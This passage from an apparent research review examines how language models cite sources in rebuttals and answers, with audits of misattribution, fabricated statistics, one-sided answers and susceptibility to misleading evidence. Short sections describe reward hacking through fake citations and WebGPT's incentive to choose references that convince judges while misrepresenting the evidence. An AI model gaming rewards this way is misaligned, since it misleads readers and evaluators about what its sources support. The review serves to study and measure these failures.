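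People preferred human replies to GPT-3.5's in 10,000 rankings by 1,879 respondents. Among replies that relied on evidence, the average rank was 2.19 for human replies and 2.56 for GPT-3.5's (lower is better). Among replies that engaged the reader with questions, the averages were 2.24 and 2.93. The evidence-based style therefore ranked better on average for both human and machine replies, although Verma and colleagues conclude that people preferred the questioning style.

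In *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models*, Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2025) tested the effect of retrieval more directly. They took 150 pairs of arguments and counter-arguments from CANDELA's Reddit data, keeping only topics on which facts could help, and shortened each text to about three sentences. For each argument, their system generated five critical questions and used them to search the web. Command R+ (104 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B then wrote replies of up to three sentences, once with the search results and once without them.

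Four people rated 75 replies for opposition, relatedness, specificity, factuality and persuasiveness, each on a three-point scale. Overall, they ranked the two models with search results highest. The benefit of search results was less clear for factuality, where Mistral with search results and Command R+, apparently without them, scored best. The human replies came last, the opposite of the result in Counterfire. However, a language model had summarized these replies and the researchers had then edited them, so they were a poor sample of how people argue. Three judge models also ranked the human replies last, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed closely with the human ratings (rank correlation 0.82).

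To find out whether the models had used the search results, the team compared every sentence in a reply with every sentence in the results. An embedding model converted each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, and the researchers calculated how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

Cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

After checking examples by hand, the researchers counted a similarity above 70 percent as use of the evidence. By this measure, Command R+ used the evidence in 82 percent of its replies and Mistral in 51 percent.

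These percentages reflect similarity, not how often the evidence supports a claim. "The new limit reduced collisions" and "The new limit did not reduce collisions" would probably score as highly similar, because they share a topic and nearly all their words. A changed number or missing qualifier may also have little effect on the score. Conversely, a conclusion that follows from two passages together may not closely resemble either of them.

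Similarity is also weak evidence of use, because a model might have produced the same content without the search. The search results averaged 5,496 words. At 20 words per sentence, a three-sentence reply and its search results form more than 800 sentence pairs, any of which could match. Comparing the replies written from memory with the same search results would be a useful control. If many of those replies also passed 70 percent, the threshold would mostly be detecting a shared topic. Such scores can also distinguish little between models. In the anti-vaccine study, GPT-4o mini and the far smaller TinyLlama both had a BERTScore of 0.84 for similarity to human replies.

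Replies that used more evidence didn't always get better ratings. On sensitive subjects such as religion and politics, the models tended to generalize, and Command R+ did so even more without search results. Raters often found these general replies more plausible than factual ones. On highly controversial topics, the models also tended to begin by acknowledging the other side, although the prompt told them not to. This took up much of a three-sentence reply, yet raters scored such replies higher than those that went straight to factual examples. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that people valued plausibility and coherence over strict accuracy. Another possible explanation is that a concession makes a reply seem responsive, while an unfamiliar statistic gives the reader something to doubt. There were only four raters, so the pattern needs replication, but if it holds, a developer who optimizes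 for ratings could end up with vaguer rebuttals.

### Arguing from quotations

In American policy debate, a competitive activity in high schools and colleges, debaters keep evidence next to the claim by preparing "cards". Each card has a long quotation from a published source with the important words highlighted, a full citation, and a "tag", which is a short claim that the quotation is supposed to support. A listener who doubts the tag can ask to see the quotation.

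Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025), in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, built DeepDebater on a database of more than 3 million evidence cards from real tournaments. For each argument, a group of agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, writes keyword queries and often goes through hundreds of cards. The agents then draft the argument and criticize it until a reviewing agent approves it or the rounds run out. The researchers require every substantive claim to be traceable to a particular card.

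Five experienced debate coaches rated the results without knowing who or what wrote them. On faithfulness, meaning how accurately the tag summarizes the card, DeepDebater averaged 4.81 out of 5 and human debaters averaged 4.05. The system also scored higher on factuality, at 4.45 to 3.98.

The coaches compared only three machine-written arguments with three human ones. Roush and colleagues repeated the exercise three times to estimate the variation, but that still leaves very few arguments. They drew the human examples at random from the database, so the comparison was with ordinary tournament work, some of it by high school students, rather than with the work of the best debaters. A card can also misrepresent its source article even when its tag is faithful, because people cut these quotations to win debates. If someone left out a qualification in the article's next paragraph, DeepDebater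 can't restore it from the card.

### Three ways to attach a citation

DeepDebater comes close to quoting first and then arguing. The system selects a passage before settling on the claim it should support, and software can check that the quotation matches the stored text. However, the system can only make arguments that the available quotations support.

In the second method, the model writes each sentence and its citation marker in one pass, with the retrieved passages in its context. This is quick, but the model has to choose the marker while composing the argument, and it may pick a passage that shares words with the sentence but doesn't support it.

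The third method is to write the reply and then search for sources. In the speed-limit example, a system might draft "Other towns that lowered their limits had fewer collisions", search for those words and attach the study in which only towns with speed bumps improved. Any citation added this way is post-rationalized, since the sentence came first. The advantage is that the search can also check the draft, if the system weakens or deletes sentences for which it finds no support.

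Most research systems retrieve documents before writing. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of methods that use outside documents, puts the share at 58 percent. Another 18 percent search after writing, 4 percent search during writing, and 20 percent work from documents supplied with the task. A system that retrieves first can still add citations after writing, by matching its draft to the documents it collected.

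Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, mostly using the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They measured coverage, which is the share of expected citations that appear in the answer, and correctness, which combines precision and recall against those citations.

| Test material | Citing while writing: coverage / correctness | Citing afterwards: coverage / correctness |
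|---|---|---|
| General questions (ALCE) | 37% / 21% | 75% / 42% |
| Long documents (LongBench-Cite) | 65% / 12% | 78% / 12% |
| Scientific papers (REASONS) | 97% / 27% | 99% / 26% |
| Claims to fact-check (FEVER) | 27% / 94% | 74% / 75% |

FEVER is the closest of these to rebuttal, and systems tested on it give either a few citations that are nearly always right or many that are right less often. The exact numbers are hard to interpret because the definitions of coverage and recall overlap, and a system with 27 percent coverage shouldn't be able to reach 94 percent on a score that includes recall. Two human raters slightly favored answers with citations added after writing. They found every claim properly backed in 78 percent of those answers and hallucinated citations in 37 percent, compared with 69 percent and 41 percent for answers with citations added during writing. "Hallucinated" here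 includes any source outside the test's reference collection, so some of these sources may exist.

Access to documents mattered more than when the model added citations. On FEVER, adding retrieval raised citation correctness from 27 to 77 percent when the model cited while writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses and citing while writing where precision matters most. For a rebuttal, their results favor citing afterwards only if the system will also revise the text, since no model in these tests had to defend an assigned side.

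### Training models to cite

Developers can train a model on examples of well-cited answers, an approach called instruction tuning. *C²-Cite* (2026) uses this approach to teach models to cite while writing. It aims to tie each citation marker to the content of its source so that the model doesn't treat markers as mere formatting.

Reinforcement learning instead has the model write its own answers, scores them and adjusts the model toward the higher-scoring ones, so the scoring rule, or reward, determines what the model learns about citation. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a project to train research agents, software splits an answer into claims and gathers the snippets cited for each. A judge model gives a claim 1 point if the snippets fully support it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An uncited claim gets 1 point if the judge decides it needs no citation and 0 otherwise. A separate format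 score measures the share of cited identifiers that match a document the system retrieved.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines content and format as follows, where F1 summarizes citation precision and recall:

Citation reward = 0.6 × F1 + 0.4 × format score

If the format score works as it does in DR Tulu, an answer that cited a real but irrelevant document for every sentence would still receive 0.4. This sensibly discourages invented identifiers, but it also rewards misattribution.

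DeepRubric's prompt tells the judge to count a statement as fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the snippet and the two texts are almost identical. A sentence that copies a finding but omits its one qualifier could meet both conditions. DR Tulu's treatment of uncited claims could encourage vagueness, because a statement too general to need a source scores as well as a specific one with full support. Neither citation reward measures whether the sources are reliable or representative, although other parts of the training may do so.

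*ATTRICITE* (2026) addresses the narrower task of finding the paper that belongs in a gap in a scholarly text. A model with 4 billion parameters gets five actions to search the Semantic Scholar database and inspect papers. It must answer with a paper it has retrieved, so it cannot name a nonexistent one. During training, the model makes eight attempts at each passage and earns a reward for choosing the paper that the original author cited. That author may have cited the wrong paper, or another paper may support the sentence better, so the model learns to reproduce scholars' citation habits, including their misattributions.

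Training that rewards answers for looking well supported could lead models to fabricate citations, much as grading can encourage guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) is a pre-registered study designed to test this. "Reward hacking" means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The hypothesis is that people and reward models prefer answers that look well sourced, and that models learn to make their answers look that way.

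The design follows the same base models through successive stages of training and includes questions about real but rarely cited sources. It also tests whether a preference model that has learned only the surface features of citations, not whether the sources exist, scores the output of later stages higher. If fabrication rises from one stage to the next while the questions stay equally difficult, missing knowledge alone can't explain the increase.

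## Real sources that do not say what the rebuttal claims

Search gets rid of most invented sources, but misattribution remains and may be the more common problem. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in research papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments, where the source of a number is a results file instead of a publication. The researchers labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. Of the numbers that lacked proper support, about four in five were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and about a fifth had no source.

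A program that accepted any number found somewhere in the agent's files would have passed 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers. Someone checking a rebuttal could make the same mistake if they searched a cited report for "20 percent", found it, and didn't notice that the figure describes a different year or group of people.

### How a statement and its source come apart

The examples below are hypothetical and continue the dispute over a town's 30 km/h speed limit.

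| Cause | What the source contains | What the rebuttal states |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads a snippet without its page | Snippet: "Collisions fell by 30 percent after the change." Next sentence on the page: "They fell just as much on roads where the limit stayed the same." | The lower limit cut collisions by 30 percent. |
| The model generalizes a finding | Fewer cyclists were hurt on 12 streets near schools. | Lower limits reduce road injuries. |
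| The model drops a qualifier | Traffic noise fell slightly, and only at night. | Lower limits make streets quieter. |
| The model merges two sources | Report A: speeds fell by a tenth in Northtown. Report B: collisions fell by a fifth in Southtown. | In Northtown, speeds fell by a tenth and collisions by a fifth. (Cites A) |
| The model gives a remembered statement the nearest link | A council page explains how the police enforce the limit and has no figures on injuries. | Pedestrians are more likely to survive a collision at 30 km/h than at 50. |

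A snippet can omit who made a claim as well as its context. Fact-checks usually quote a false claim before rejecting it, so an excerpt may contain only the false claim. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study of legal research tools, describes a similar mistake in which Westlaw's assistant attributed a policy to a court when the opinion had only described the defendant announcing it.

Generalized findings and dropped qualifiers come from summarizing. A summary has to leave something out, and a sentence about a study still reads well without the study's place, period or sample size.

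Merging can happen when the model is given several documents and must work out from the text which fact came from which. The last error in the table is different because the statement is true and the model didn't need a document to write it. The retrieved page is about speed limits, so it looks like a suitable source, and a reader who already believes the statement has little reason to open the link.

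### Where research systems introduce the errors

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors through three open-source deep research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each system divides the work among several components that run on language models. A searcher condenses the retrieved web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

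The team sampled sentences from each component's output for 20 research questions. A judge model checked whether the material the component had received fully supported each sentence. If it didn't, the component had added something of its own. If it did, the judge checked whether the component had kept the citations. The judge agreed with human annotators on 76 percent of 50 test sentences.

Components that condensed one document at a time did best, with mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of cases. AI-Q's searcher also summarized all the documents returned for a query together, and 62 percent of the sentences in those summaries had a mistake, as did 71 percent of those in its researcher's notes. These counts include missing citations as well as unsupported content. The difference is consistent with models confusing documents that they read together, but the components ran on different models, and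 weaker models probably account for part of it.

Snippets copied word for word had lost necessary context in only 3.8 percent of cases in AI-Q and 6.4 percent in MS-Agent. These figures may understate the problem, because the judge checked whether the full document supported the snippet. An accurate snippet could pass even if it omitted a qualification that appears later in the document.

Later components can repeat an early error. In one case, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator passed it on unchanged. But the orchestrator introduced most of the errors in the final reports: 85 percent in AI-Q, 53 percent in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, about 70 percent of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, such as a missing marker on a sentence that the notes did support. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which a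 reader can't open.

TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model, failed in a worse way. Unsupported content made up 95 percent of the errors in its reports, and Hirsch and colleagues repeatedly found precise, invented statistics attached to real sources that didn't contain them. Citations fully supported only 7 percent of TrajectoryKit's sentences that needed evidence, compared with 59 percent for AI-Q. Yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality, so a reader could not have told from the writing how poor the citations were.

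The researchers then gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher agent's notes. Citation precision rose from 87.6 to 94.1 percent and recall from 64.5 to 69.7 percent. An instruction not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount. Each figure has a standard error of 2 to 4 points, so neither gain is certain, but both changes are easy to make.

### Working links and unsupported statements

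In the broadest of the 2026 audits, *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer research questions with web search, then fetched every page the models cited. Software checked whether each link worked, and a judge model separately decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the statement. The paper calls this last measure "factual accuracy", although it measures only whether the page supports the statement.

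For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were on topic. The share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Some newer versions scored lower than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored 48 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2. Developers have since released stronger models.

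More searching made cited sources less likely to support the claims attached to them. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, support fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92 percent of links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts when they have more passages to combine. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed reports, with more specifics to get wrong. Either problem would affect a system that keeps searching until it finds something to say against a claim.

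An audit's results depend heavily on how it treats partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built on unsolved biomedical questions, first checks whether a cited paper exists and then whether it supports the claim. Three models produced 4,649 citations to real papers. A judge model rated 37.4 percent as supporting the claim, 46.7 percent as partly supporting it and 15.9 percent as citing the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6 percent. Most generalized findings and dropped qualifiers would fall in the partly supported group, which was the largest. Counting that group as successes raises the success rate from 37 to 84 percent.

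Citing the wrong papers had no detectable association with whether the rest of the answer was well grounded. Readers therefore can't infer that an otherwise sound answer cites the right papers.

Scoring rules probably explain some of the disagreement between audits. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* lists the benchmark's own citation support results as 78 percent for OpenAI's deep research agent and 94 percent for Claude with search, far above most of the rates in Onweller and colleagues' newer audit. But the newer audit used strict rules. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, failed any statement the judge was uncertain about, and scored each citation separately, so two sources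 that jointly supported a sentence could both fail.

The judges also make errors. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), the best of 14 judge models scored an original report above a copy with a planted error less than half the time, although scoring a whole report is harder than checking one sentence against one page. Comparisons between systems within an audit are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

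### Answers to disputed claims

The audit closest to rebuttal is *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, by Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025). They tested four chat assistants with web search on 100 claims from published fact-checks about health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. A judge model divided the answers into atomic claims and compared each one with the pages the assistant had cited. The judge found support for 86 percent of Perplexity's atomic claims, 85 percent of GPT-5's, 83 percent of GPT-4o's and 74 percent of Qwen Chat's.

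These rates are high partly because a claim passed if any source cited in the answer supported it. GPT-5 cited 20 sources per answer on average, so the link beside a sentence might contain nothing relevant even when another link had the evidence. The claims being rebutted were also relatively easy because fact-checkers had already answered them, and about 89 percent of the answers from the two OpenAI models cited at least one fact-checking site. An assistant rebutting a new claim would not have a fact-check to cite.

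Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepTRACE* that the choice of link matters a great deal. In August 2025, they put 303 questions, more than half of them on contested public issues, to nine search and deep research systems. A judge model compared every statement in an answer with every source the answer listed, producing a grid that showed which citations would be correct. The researchers compared each system's actual citations with this grid to measure support both by citation and by statement.

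| System | Citations that supported their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79% | 13% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72% | 75% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62% | 90% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58% | 98% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50% (40% in the paper's text) | 54% |
| GPT-5, ordinary search | 31% | 59% |

For the three other systems, all ordinary search tools, between 40 and 68 percent of citations were accurate. These tools often retrieved a source that supported the statement but cited an irrelevant one instead.

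More than half of Perplexity's citations were accurate, but almost none of its relevant statements had support. This could happen if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. A system can therefore get a respectable citation score even when the sentences its argument depends on lack support. The judge's decisions had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators, so small differences between systems mean little.

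### Finding the right article, and getting the law right

Two well-known audits measured something other than just whether a cited source supports the claim. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a March 2025 test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

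The tools rarely declined to answer when they couldn't identify the article. They also made up some links and cited copied or syndicated versions instead of the original articles. The paid chatbots gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. The test measured whether the tools could identify an article and, through the links, whether the cited pages existed. It can't show how often a tool misstates an article that it has correctly identified.

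SourceCheckup (2025) measured whether cited sources supported medical answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a health article that reviews it, reports that valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models with retrieval. The article adds that a source must also be adequate for the user's purpose, and that this depends on the study's design, date and participants.

In the Stanford legal study, researchers put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, between March and May 2024. People with legal expertise graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support a key point. By this combined measure, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one in six questions, and Westlaw's tool on a third.

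These totals don't measure how common misattribution was, because the graders assessed citations only in answers that were factually correct. A wrong answer with a bad citation counted only as wrong. The category does isolate errors that fact-checking alone would miss. In the study's hypothetical example, an answer correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

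*Hallucination-Free?* takes its title from LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations. The paper argues that this promise could be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool that cited the same famous case for every question would also meet that standard. All three products have had more than two years to change since the test, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

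### Testing whether the model relied on the source

None of these audits measured reliance, because a page can support a sentence whether or not the model used it. Wallat and colleagues say a model relies on a document only if the document affected its statement. Changing the relevant information in the document should therefore make the model change its statement or take it from another source. Adding an irrelevant document that leaves the answer unchanged should also leave the citation unchanged.

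The researchers ran the second test on Command R+, which Cohere had trained for retrieval. They gave it real questions from Google users, each with five Wikipedia passages, and recorded which passage it cited for each phrase in its answer. They then added one of those phrases, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked the question again with the altered document among the passages. A document that merely ends with "Emperor penguin" gives no reason to believe that the emperor penguin is the largest penguin, so the model should not cite it for that claim.

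| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for that phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The percentages measure how often the model cited a decoy that the researchers had planted, counting only the cases in which it repeated the original phrase (63 to 70 percent of the total). There may be no decoy in normal use, so the results don't mean that 57 percent of ordinary citations are post-rationalized. In the experiment by Khan and Bhuyan described earlier, about one citation in seven moved to a planted phrase.

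The low rate for random documents indicates that matching words alone were seldom enough for the model to cite a passage. The model seems to have cited passages that contained the right words and were on the right topic, a combination that also makes a misattributed citation look plausible to a reader.

The result has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They tested one model on one set of questions. Adding text to a document may also change how the model arrives at its answer, in which case the second run isn't a reliable test of the first. The experiment shows that citations depend on wording, but not that the answer came from memory, since the model could have read the fact in one passage and cited another.

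Citations that a system adds after writing need no such test, because the sentences came first. Suppose a model writes from memory that fewer children are hurt on slower streets, and software then finds a hospital study with that result. If the search had returned a different hospital's study, only the link would have changed. The study is good evidence about injuries, but the link to it doesn't show how the model reached its claim.

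### Whether a reader needs more than support

One reply is that readers care about whether the statement is true, not about the model's reasoning. The hospital study helps them decide that, however the system found the study. People also look up references for facts they already remember, and nobody thinks the references are worse for that. The reply is convincing for a single statement that the reader can check.

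Wallat and colleagues answer that checking is difficult in fields such as law and medicine, where the documents are complicated. A reader who can't judge whether a document supports a statement may trust the answer because the model appears to have relied on that document. That trust is misplaced if the model didn't rely on it. The reader can't observe this, which is a reason for developers to test it.

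The Stanford researchers noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled decision without citing the decision. In one answer, the wording came from a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point, and the case appeared only in the search results below the answer. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote the text and added citations afterward, leaving out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. A reader who checked the visible citations would have seen only that one was missing, not that the sentence came from an overruled case and was probably wrong.

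The reply faces a harder test when the rebuttal's conclusion is assigned. Suppose a user tells a model to argue that the town's speed limit has made the streets safer, and the model accurately cites a study in which injuries fell. If that study had found a rise instead, a model that relies on its sources couldn't keep the sentence and citation unchanged. But it would still have to argue for the same conclusion, so it would probably search again, find a more favorable study and cite that one accurately. The citations would fully support both versions of the rebuttal. Both versions might also pass a test of reliance, because the model would have taken each sentence from the study it cites.

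The reader can therefore trust each sentence as a description of its source, but the model's conclusion adds nothing to that. How much the existence of a well-supported rebuttal should affect someone's belief depends on a ratio:

Weight of the rebuttal = chance of finding supporting sources if its conclusion is true ÷ chance of finding them if its conclusion is false

If a system could find supporting sources for 95 percent of true conclusions and 90 percent of false ones, it would be about 1.06 times as likely to find them for a true conclusion as for a false one. A ratio of 1 would give the reader no information about whether the conclusion is true. These percentages are illustrative, and the ratio will be much higher for claims on which all the published evidence points one way. The individual studies keep whatever weight they have as evidence, once the reader allows for how the model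 chose them.

Vykopal and colleagues' audit offers some evidence that a slant in the request doesn't show up in support rates. They phrased each claim both as a fact-checker who wanted to verify it and as a believer who wanted to confirm it. For each of the four assistants, the share of supported statements differed by little more than one percentage point between the two phrasings. This is a weaker manipulation than assigning a conclusion, because the assistants were free to reject the claim under either phrasing. An audit that assigned conclusions would also need to record which sources the model found but left out, because neither support nor reliance depends on those sources.

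## Accurate citations that still mislead

Suppose that of 100 comparable studies of towns that lowered their speed limits, 80 found no effect on collisions and 20 found a drop. Someone claims that lower limits generally make no difference, and a model replies with five sentences, each accurately describing and citing one of the 20 studies. Every sentence has full support and every citation supports its sentence, so citation recall and precision are both 100 percent. But many readers would conclude that research generally finds a drop, which is false.

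### What a checker would have to know

A checker who opens the five sources will find nothing wrong. The rebuttal could read the same whether all 100 studies found a drop or only these five did. To object, the checker has to know about the other 95 studies, either from a systematic review, which collects the research on a question according to stated rules, or from a new search.

With the full list, the selection is easy to see. If someone picked five of the 100 studies at random, the chance that all five had found a drop would be about 1 in 4,900:

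(20/100) × (19/99) × (18/98) × (17/97) × (16/96) ≈ 0.0002

The checker also has to know whether the studies are comparable. If the 20 followed towns for several years and the 80 for only a few weeks, citing only the longer studies could be good judgment. A count of 80 to 20 also doesn't prove that lower limits do nothing. At the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, about five studies in 100 would report an effect by chance even if there were none, and some of those would report a rise. Twenty drops is well above that, so lower limits may have a small effect that most of the studies were too small to detect, or the 20 may share a flaw.

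Whether the selection misleads also depends on the claim being rebutted. A single study that found a drop in collisions is enough to refute "No study has ever found a drop in collisions". The other 80 studies are irrelevant to that claim, but they are most of the evidence when the claim is about what generally happens.

A fairer rebuttal can even get lower citation scores. Suppose the model adds "Most comparable studies found no effect" and cites five of the 80. Five studies can't establish what most of 100 found, so the new sentence lacks support. Recall falls to 5/6 and precision to 5/10, although the reader now has a more accurate picture. To avoid this drop, the model would need to cite a systematic review, and many topics don't have one.

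### How the evidence becomes one-sided

In a rebuttal system, the selection starts with the instruction to oppose the claim. The model then writes queries such as "lower speed limits reduce collisions", which match the 20 studies better than the 80. Some systems, such as CANDELA, also filter out passages that support the original claim.

Ranking can bias the reply even when the model receives evidence from both sides. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly seven models used sets of conflicting evidence. They used a separate small model to estimate how much each piece of evidence raised the probability of the response, averaged over all combinations of the other pieces. They then converted these contributions into an inequality score from 0 (equal use) to 100 (one piece accounts for everything). With two pieces,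 the score is the difference between their percentage shares.

On questions with opposing perspectives, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had an imbalance score of 34.5, equivalent to a split of about 67 to 33 between two pieces of evidence. Yet the supplied evidence supported 92.5 percent of the atomic claims in its summaries. Yang and colleagues infer that the bias comes mainly from which evidence the model selects, since its summaries accurately reported that evidence. GPT-5 was only slightly more even, at 29.8. The score is rough, but its agreement with two human annotators was about as high as their agreement with each other (kappa of 0.50 to 0.52).

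Models in these tests favored evidence that came early in the prompt. When documents described different things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69 percent of the total contribution to Llama 3.1 8B's summaries. Other research has found that larger models favor later evidence, so the direction of the bias may vary. Either way, a search tool that orders the results also influences what the reply says.

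Training can reinforce selective citation. OpenAI built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and collected quotations to back its answers. People compared the answers and judged their accuracy from the quotations, because it is easier to decide whether a source supports a statement than whether the statement is true. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) warned that this gave models an incentive to pick references that would convince the judges, even if the selection misrepresented the evidence as a whole. They saw an early sign of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions and stance of a question, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. They didn't measure how much of it came from the training. But the same incentive exists wherever a reward depends on how well the cited sources support an answer and ignores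 the sources left out.

### One-sided answers to debate questions

Four years later, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured one-sidedness directly. Their DeepTRACE audit includes 168 questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public debates. The wording favors one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Answering such a question is close to rebutting the opposite claim. A judge model labeled each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral, and an answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for and one against.

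| System | One-sided answers | Answers both one-sided and strongly confident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 55% | 15% |
| YouChat, deep research | 63% | 20% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-5, ordinary search | 70% | 16% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80% | 11% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 95% | 0% |

GPT-5's deep research mode had the best citations in the audit, but its answers were still one-sided more than half the time. They averaged 142 statements, which was long enough to cover both sides. In one example, the researchers asked about the same debate from both directions and got a one-sided answer each time. Copilot's results show that a cautious tone doesn't guarantee balance either.

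The measure is lenient because a single opposing sentence among 141 others is enough to pass. But it is harsh on answers that are appropriately one-sided because nearly all the evidence points one way, and the audit didn't compare the answers with the evidence. ProCon chooses questions on which people disagree, which makes such cases less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### When the source itself is wrong

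A citation can also accurately reflect an unreliable source. In an example from Nakano and colleagues, someone asks WebGPT whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed. WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. It quoted a website, so the answer could pass a test that checks only whether the source supports it. X asks people who rate Community Notes, its crowd-written corrections, about the quality of the sources, but citation recall and precision don't measure source quality.

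The damage from a bad source depends on how readily a model accepts what it reads. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested this on 107 contentious issues from ProCon. They asked neutrally worded questions, first with no arguments in the prompt and then with various mixes of human-written arguments for and against. They ran five models on every issue and four more on the ten issues on which the first five disagreed most.

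For eight of the nine models, a single contrary argument moved the model's stance on at least one issue by more than 50 percentage points. Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, when it saw only arguments against it. After the researchers added one argument in favor, it opposed the law in just 6.7 percent of answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues, but it favored removal every time when it saw only arguments in favor, and opposed removal 97 percent of the time when it saw only arguments against.

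Other stances hardly moved, and a few shifted slightly away from the arguments supplied. The questions were matters of opinion, so changing sides wasn't an error, and Triedman and Shmatikov take no position on how open-minded a model should be. For a fact-check, though, the result means that the choice of documents may determine the verdict.

On factual questions, going along with the evidence can be wrong. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without fabricated supporting evidence. With the evidence, GPT-5's average rating for the subtlest false claims rose from 1.9 to 3.9. Across models, belief in false claims rose by an average of 93 percent, and accuracy on the subtlest ones fell by 43.8 to 82.5 percent of its original level. In 29 percent of cases, the models also replaced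 a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, with a riskier one.

People might not have done much better, since domain experts judged 89.5 percent of the fabricated evidence credible. The models also saw only evidence in favor of each claim, while a real search often returns some against it. But Yang and colleagues included conflicting evidence, and models still had trouble telling good evidence from bad. When some of the evidence was misinformation, GPT-5 was the most accurate of their seven models, at 61.5 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 38.6 percent, although the supplied evidence supported 90 percent of the atomic claims in its answers.

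### Evidence against what a model already holds

A model could detect a bad source by comparing it with what it learned in training, but this would be harmful when the training is out of date and the source is right. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested both situations. They had seven models judge claims repeatedly without evidence and counted a verdict as confident if it never changed. They then supplied misleading evidence where the model had been right and accurate evidence where it had been wrong. A separate set of claims concerned events after the models' training.

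The table covers confident verdicts only.

| Model | Kept a correct verdict despite misleading evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict after accurate evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict about a recent event |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 26% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 29% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51% | 30% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 25% | 54% |
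| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% | 95% |

DeepSeek-V3 was the only model that was corrected by accurate evidence more often (41 percent) than it was misled by misleading evidence (28 percent). Llama 3 8B was corrected 31 percent of the time and misled 70 percent of the time. Mistral 7B was as persistent as DeepSeek-V3, but it was rarely confident, so its percentages are based on few claims.

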